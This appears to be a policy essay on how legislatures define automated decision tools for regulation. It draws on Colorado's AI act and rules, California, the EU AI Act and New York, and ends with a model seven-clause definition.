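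The drawback is that the list leaves things out. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado's 2024 act covered legal services and the 2026 act does not, so a law firm can now use software to turn away injured clients without telling them. The entries can be unclear too. The August draft of Colorado's rules counts instalment plans as a financial service, and Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that this might cover people paying for a phone in instalments. A firm can also try to describe its decision as something not on the list. Colorado covers the lease or purchase of a home, so a company that rents out rooms in shared houses might sell "memberships" and argue that it grants no leases.

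Named exclusions work in the opposite direction, by taking technologies out of scope. Colorado excludes 14 by name, from anti-virus software to web hosting. Draft California rules from March 2024, which CIPL describes, listed the same 14 but excluded them only if they did not make a decision or substantially facilitate one. Colorado attaches a condition only to spreadsheets, so databases are excluded unconditionally, and almost every résumé ranker contains a database. A vendor could sell its ranker as "a candidate database with smart sorting" and claim the exclusion. A court would probably reject the claim, but the vendor's customers might rely on it for years before any court ruled. California's condition prevents this, but it makes firms assess a system's influence on decisions, which the exclusion was supposed to spare them.

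Exclusions can also treat similar systems differently. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* cites the EU AI Act's exclusion for systems used only for military purposes. A system that serves both an army and a police force may be high-risk, so the same software can change category when a police force buys it.

### Testing for harm and for influence

A legislature could base its definition on how severe a wrong decision would be and whether anyone could reverse it. This test targets what the legislature cares about, but it adds uncertainty because each firm must predict how much harm its own tool might do, and has a reason to predict little. Colorado's August draft used this kind of test to decide how much firms must do. It presumed that human review was commercially reasonable when a decision affected a "basic human need", and Crenshaw complained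 that the undefined phrase could cover every job.

Reversibility is easier to judge, because it depends partly on whether a firm can delay a decision while someone checks it. The same draft told firms to suspend an adverse decision, where possible, during a correction or review. Crenshaw thought a landlord could not reasonably wait 45 days to refuse a new lease. A landlord probably could, but a hospital deciding which patient to treat first could not. A legislature can get most of the benefit of these tests by listing the gravest decisions itself, such as eviction or stopping a benefit. The list will miss some grave decisions, but firms will not have to guess which ones the law covers.

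Influence tests are meant to separate tools that make decisions from tools that only inform them. If the law covers only tools that replace a person, a firm can easily avoid it by adding someone to approve the results. In *Assessing the Assessments*, a report for the privacy group EPIC, Tobin-Miyaji argues for covering tools that assist a decision, because research shows that people rely too much on automated systems. She also describes an algorithm meant to warn hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A study of 27,000 patients found that it missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Doctors made every decision, but the missed warnings could still have harmed patients.

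Covering every tool that assists a decision would bring in many harmless ones. Colorado's existing privacy rules reduce this problem by tying a firm's duties to how much influence the tool has. According to CIPL, the rules sort automated processing into three levels by how much a person contributes. Consumers can opt out of profiling at the two more automated levels. At the third, where a human reviewer meaningfully considers the data and can change the outcome, the firm need not honour an opt-out but must still disclose the profiling and the reviewer's role in it. A firm that exaggerates its employees' role therefore has to do so in public, where a former employee might contradict it.

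Presumptions, such as Colorado's for scores and rankings, put the burden of proof on the firm, which alone knows how it made its decision. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, Fisher Phillips thought the August version would apply to most software that screens applicants, ranks résumés or scores interviews. An employer willing to comply doesn't need to rebut the presumption, but one that wants to avoid the requirements must pay for records to support its case. How many succeed depends on what the law accepts as rebuttal.

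AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, wanted the rules to treat documented cut-offs, such as a past bankruptcy or a minimum credit score, as independent factors that rebut the presumption. Unlike a bankruptcy, which is a public fact about the applicant, a credit score is a prediction made by other software. If a fixed minimum score counted as independent, a lender could take almost any model outside the law by turning its output into a cut-off.

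### Size, and duties that rise with risk

A size threshold is the easiest test to apply, because a firm knows its own revenue and headcount. But a small landlord can buy the same scoring software as a large one, and a wrongful refusal harms the tenant just as much. The ADA's threshold may have left medium-sized firms with the heaviest burden. Employers can also stay under a threshold by splitting a company or hiring through an agency. A threshold based on the number of people a tool assesses would track risk more closely than one based on the number of people a firm employs.

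When duties rise with risk, firms have less to lose by misjudging the lower boundary. A firm that wrongly thinks Colorado's act covers its tool, for example, may only have posted a notice it did not need. But each tier has its own boundary, and firms will contest the boundary of the costly tier. An employer might keep applicants "on file" for months without rejecting them, then argue that it has made no adverse decision and owes them no explanation. Firms may also carry out only part of a duty, as many sites did under the cookie rules when they put up the banner but left out a working way to refuse.

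### Examples, rulings and safe harbours

Regulators can also reduce doubt without changing the definition. Worked examples are inexpensive and have been used the longest, with mixed results. HHS had to keep repeating its explanations of HIPAA, and French websites responded more to fines than to guidance on cookies. A bad example can also create doubt. Crenshaw noticed that Colorado's August draft gave the example of a bank sending an unpaid credit card to collections, although collections did not fit the draft's own definition of a financial service. Firms may also imitate a favourable example only superficially, for instance by renaming a ranking feature "search".

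With an advance ruling, a firm describes a tool and the regulator decides whether the law covers it. The US tax authority gives such rulings for a fee, and only the taxpayer who asked can rely on the answer. The closest equivalent in privacy law is the ICO's telephone line for data breaches, where about a third of callers learned that they had nothing to report. If 3,000 Colorado firms each asked one question and each answer took five hours, the regulator would need about eight full-time employees, but the legislature funded two-fifths of one position. A firm can also describe its tool too favorably, so a ruling should protect the firm only if the description was accurate.

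In a sandbox, a regulator supervises a few firms while they try out a product, often with some rules relaxed. The UK's financial regulator opened one in 2016, the EU AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI, and CIPL reports that California's governor ordered one for generative AI projects in 2023. Sandboxes suit a new kind of tool that nobody knows how to classify, but they can do little for 10,000 employers with ordinary résumé rankers. A firm may also advertise its place in one as if the regulator had approved the product.

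Safe harbours vary a great deal in how much doubt they remove. The Colorado General Assembly wrote three into the 2026 act:

- Insurers that are subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.
- Schools and colleges can use their existing procedures for student records and appeals.
- Lenders that send the notices required by federal credit law comply only if those notices also satisfy Colorado's requirements.

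An insurer can stop reading at that point, but a lender must still work out everything Colorado requires. Crenshaw asked for a further safe harbour for firms that follow California's rules, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, or Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it may require nothing of a firm that has an employee take part in each decision. Such a firm could then be excused from Colorado's duties without doing anything. The EU's main safe harbour, for providers that follow official standards, has been of little use so far because most of the standards are late.

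### Cure periods, penalties and who enforces

A cure period gives a firm time to correct a violation before the regulator can penalise it. The ICO's cookie campaign, which brought nearly all the failing sites into line, is good evidence that cure periods can work, but the ICO had checked every site on its list. Where a regulator checks few firms, a firm that wants to save money can sensibly wait for a letter before complying. Colorado's 60-day cure period expires in 2030, and from January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods he offered and how many firms missed them. Before the legislature has to decide whether to renew the period, those reports should show whether it is bringing firms into line or encouraging them to wait.

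In the earlier model, a penalty that grows with the shortfall avoids the extremes that a flat fine can produce. Experience with suspicious activity reports also suggests that heavier fines can lead to more reports without more prosecutions. The harm from a missing AI notice is hard to measure in money, but a regulator can count the people a tool was used on. If fines depended on that count, firms could keep poor records to avoid them, so a missing record should count against the firm.

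Colorado's act also limits firms' ability to shift discrimination liability onto each other. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a contract clause that protects either from liability for its own discrimination is generally void. This stops a large vendor from making a small employer pay for the vendor's mistakes, though the vendor can still demand unnecessary paperwork.

Private plaintiffs find violations that an understaffed agency would miss, as the ADA website cases show, but they find the ones that lawyers can see from outside the company. With hiring software, they would sue over a missing notice far more often than over a badly tested tool. A public agency can find hidden violations only if it looks for them, which New York City's department rarely did.

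### A hundred tools and a thousand hours

A narrow definition can protect people better than a cautious response to a vague one, as an example with invented numbers shows. A firm has 1,000 hours for compliance and 100 tools, 10 of which are dangerous and cause 90% of the harm. If it gives every tool a thin review of 10 hours, it prevents 25% of the harm. If it gives only the 10 dangerous tools a full review of 100 hours each, it prevents 80% of the harm they would do, or 72% of the total.

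If the tools the definition covers cause a share *s* of all harm, full reviews prevent 0.8 × *s*. That is more than the 25% prevented by a thin review of every tool when *s* is above 31.25%. A definition that covered exactly the dangerous tools would prevent 72% of the harm. One that covered four dangerous tools and six harmless ones would cover tools that cause about 37% of the harm and prevent 29%. With only three dangerous tools it would prevent 22%, less than the thin review. So the definition can miss most of the dangerous tools and still prevent more harm than the thin review.

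That conclusion depends on harm being concentrated in a few tools. If all 100 tools were equally harmful, any 10 of them would account for 10% of the harm, and full reviews of those 10 would prevent only 8%.

It also depends on firms staying inside the definition. A vendor might redesign some covered tools, or a manager might start approving their results in bulk, so that the law no longer covers them and nobody reviews them. The table shows the share of all harm that full reviews would then prevent, compared with 25% for the thin review.

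| Share of harm the definition covers | No avoidance | A third of that harm escapes | Half of it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 48% | 36% |
| 50% | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| 35% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

If half the covered harm escapes review, the definition must initially cover 62.5% of all harm to be the better choice. The real effect could be worse than the table shows, because the firms with the most dangerous tools may have the strongest reasons to avoid a review.

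But some avoidance helps people. If a firm avoids the definition by having a trained employee actually decide each case, and this prevents 40% of the harm from those tools, the middle row's last figure rises from 20% to 30%, and the narrow definition is again the better choice. A legislature should worry less about avoidance that improves decisions than about avoidance that only changes the paperwork.

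The comparison has so far assumed that firms facing a vague definition review everything, but New York's record gives more reason to expect them to do nothing. If half of firms did the thin review and the other half did nothing, they would prevent 12.5% of the harm on average, and a clear definition would need to cover only about 16% of the harm to prevent more.

### The case for leaving some doubt

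Legislators may have good reason to leave the boundary somewhat unclear, because firms can see exactly how to stay outside a clear one. If a law covers software that contributes more than half of an applicant's score, vendors will set the weight at 49%. An employer that doesn't know where the line is can't plan so precisely, and may keep well away from it. The US government left "suspicious" undefined in its bank reporting rules partly for this reason.

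Lists of techniques also go out of date as AI systems change. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI partly by an annex of techniques, but the final act has no such annex. The law firm Linklaters argues that no clear line could separate AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, from the arcade game Frogger. It adds that other fields of law have similar grey areas, such as copyright's distinction between an idea and its expression.

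Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is among the vaguest terms. Leaving the definition to judges would not solve the problem, because theirs would have to meet the same six requirements. He concedes that lawyers trained in common law countries are more comfortable with definitions that courts develop. A vague definition also deters avoidance only when firms expect enforcement; otherwise, they can cite the vagueness as a respectable reason to do nothing.

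A clear definition that a regulator can amend is a better answer to both arguments. Colorado clarified its influence test by rule within about six months of the act's signing, on a timetable the Colorado Attorney General had published in advance. A review clause that requires the regulator or legislature to reconsider the definition at fixed intervals makes it harder to leave an outdated list in place.

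This answer fails in several situations. A regulator usually cannot go beyond its statute, so Colorado's attorney general can explain "materially influence" but cannot put legal services back on the list. Rules may also come too late to help, as the EU's guidelines did. Even Colorado's quick process left firms 43 days between adoption and the start date, though Crenshaw had asked for at least a year. A vendor can also redesign a product in a few weeks, and the regulator has to notice the change.

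Each review also gives firms a reason to delay complying, as some American cities may now be doing with the federal web standard. Reviews favour whoever can afford to comment on every draft. So a clear definition probably still needs one deliberately vague clause against avoidance, applied only to firms that rearrange their affairs to escape the law.

### A model definition

The clauses below are one way to combine these tools. The numbers are placeholders that a legislature would have to replace with values based on evidence.

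> **1. Decisions.** This act applies when a firm decides whether a particular person gets or keeps paid work, a home, credit, a bank account, insurance, a place at a school or college, medical treatment or a public benefit. It also applies when a firm sets that person's pay, hours, price or deposit for one of these things.

The list is closed, so a ticket seller can tell from it that it is not covered. "Paid work" includes freelancers so that an employer cannot avoid the law by reclassifying its staff, and "a home" applies whether or not the landlord calls the contract a lease.

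> **2. Tools.** The act covers a tool if it produces a score, rank, label, prediction or recommendation about that person, and either nobody considers the person's case individually or whoever decides could see the output before deciding. A firm can show that the act does not cover a tool by producing a record, made at the time of the decision, that an employee considered the case and decided before the output was available to her.

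Under this clause, coverage depends on when the tool's output was available rather than how much the tool mattered, and a computer log can usually show the timing. The clause doesn't mention AI, so nobody has to decide what AI is. It covers even a score that a recruiter sees and ignores, and this breadth is tolerable only because the basic duties are light. A recruiter could try to avoid the clause by entering "reject" for everyone and then changing her mind after seeing the scores, so the regulator should treat each change as a new decision made after seeing the output.

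> **3. Exclusions.** The act does not cover a tool that only stores, finds, transcribes, translates or shortens information for a person to read, whatever the tool is called. It also does not cover a fixed requirement that the firm published before the person applied, unless the requirement depends on a score or prediction.

The first sentence describes what a tool does, so a vendor gains nothing by calling its ranker a database. The second exempts a spreadsheet that a university uses to enforce a published minimum grade average of 3.0, because applicants can check the minimum before they apply. The act still covers a lender's minimum credit score.

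> **4. Duties.** A firm must name every covered tool on a public list, say what it is for, and offer a human review to anyone it refuses. The developer must test the tool for errors and bias every year if its customers together use it on more than 5,000 people a year, or if anyone uses it to evict people, end their medical treatment or stop their benefits.

The threshold is based on the number of people, regardless of the firm's size. A small landlord with a popular scoring tool has to list it, while the vendor has to test it and can spread the cost over all its customers. To account for severity and reversibility, the definition covers three named decisions with no minimum number of people, because a single wrong eviction does serious harm that is hard to undo.

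> **5. Answers.** The regulator must publish worked examples, answer written questions about particular tools within 30 days, and publish each answer without the firm's name. A firm that described its tool accurately can rely on the answer until six months after the regulator withdraws it.

Publishing the answers makes rulings affordable because one firm's question can settle the matter for hundreds of others. The six months protect firms that relied on an answer the regulator later regrets. The clause will fail if the legislature does not pay for the staff.

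> **6. Mistakes.** A firm that wrongly left out a tool has 60 days to correct the mistake if it wrote down its reasons beforehand. Otherwise the penalty rises with the number of people affected and the duties missed. Only the regulator can enforce the list and the testing. A person who asked for a human review and did not get one can sue for the review and a fixed sum.

A firm earns the cure period by writing down its reasons, which takes little work and gives an inspector a record to review. People can sue only over violations they have experienced themselves, so lawyers can't file in bulk over missing list entries. The fixed sum gives ordinary people a reason to sue, although California's experience with the same idea suggests some serial plaintiffs would still appear.

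> **7. Changes.** The regulator must review clauses 1 and 3 every two years, and it can add or remove entries by rule with six months' notice. The act still applies if a firm changes a tool or process mainly to avoid the act and the change leaves people no better protected.

Some legislatures will not let a regulator widen a law that carries penalties, so they would have to make the changes themselves. The definition's last sentence is deliberately vague. It exempts an employer that avoids the act by having trained people decide before they see any score, because applicants benefit from that.

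Several cases remain doubtful under this text. The interview summariser is outside the definition if it only shortens answers, but one that always drops the candidate's strongest answer has influenced the decision without producing a score or label. A rota that uses workers' punctuality scores is covered because clause 1 mentions hours. It is arguable whether a rota built only from the shifts people say they can work is a "recommendation about that person", and the regulator should settle this with a published example.

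The act covers the loan officer's chatbot if he asks it for a view of the applicant. The definition is clear in that case but hard to apply, because the bank may never find out that he asked. It is less clear for the sepsis algorithm, since a doctor who receives no warning has seen no output, and the patients the algorithm misses are the ones who most need protection. Clause 2 could count the absence of a warning as an output, but the act would then also cover every smoke alarm in a hospital unless the regulator excluded them.

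The definition probably excludes targeted advertising. Tobin-Miyaji cites reports of advertisers using race, gender, income or stand-ins such as postcodes to choose who sees adverts for jobs and homes. If a woman never sees a job advert, nobody has made a decision about a particular applicant, so clause 1 does not apply. A legislature could add "deciding who is told about" to the clause, but it would then have to say whether the clause covers a shop that puts a vacancy notice in its own window.
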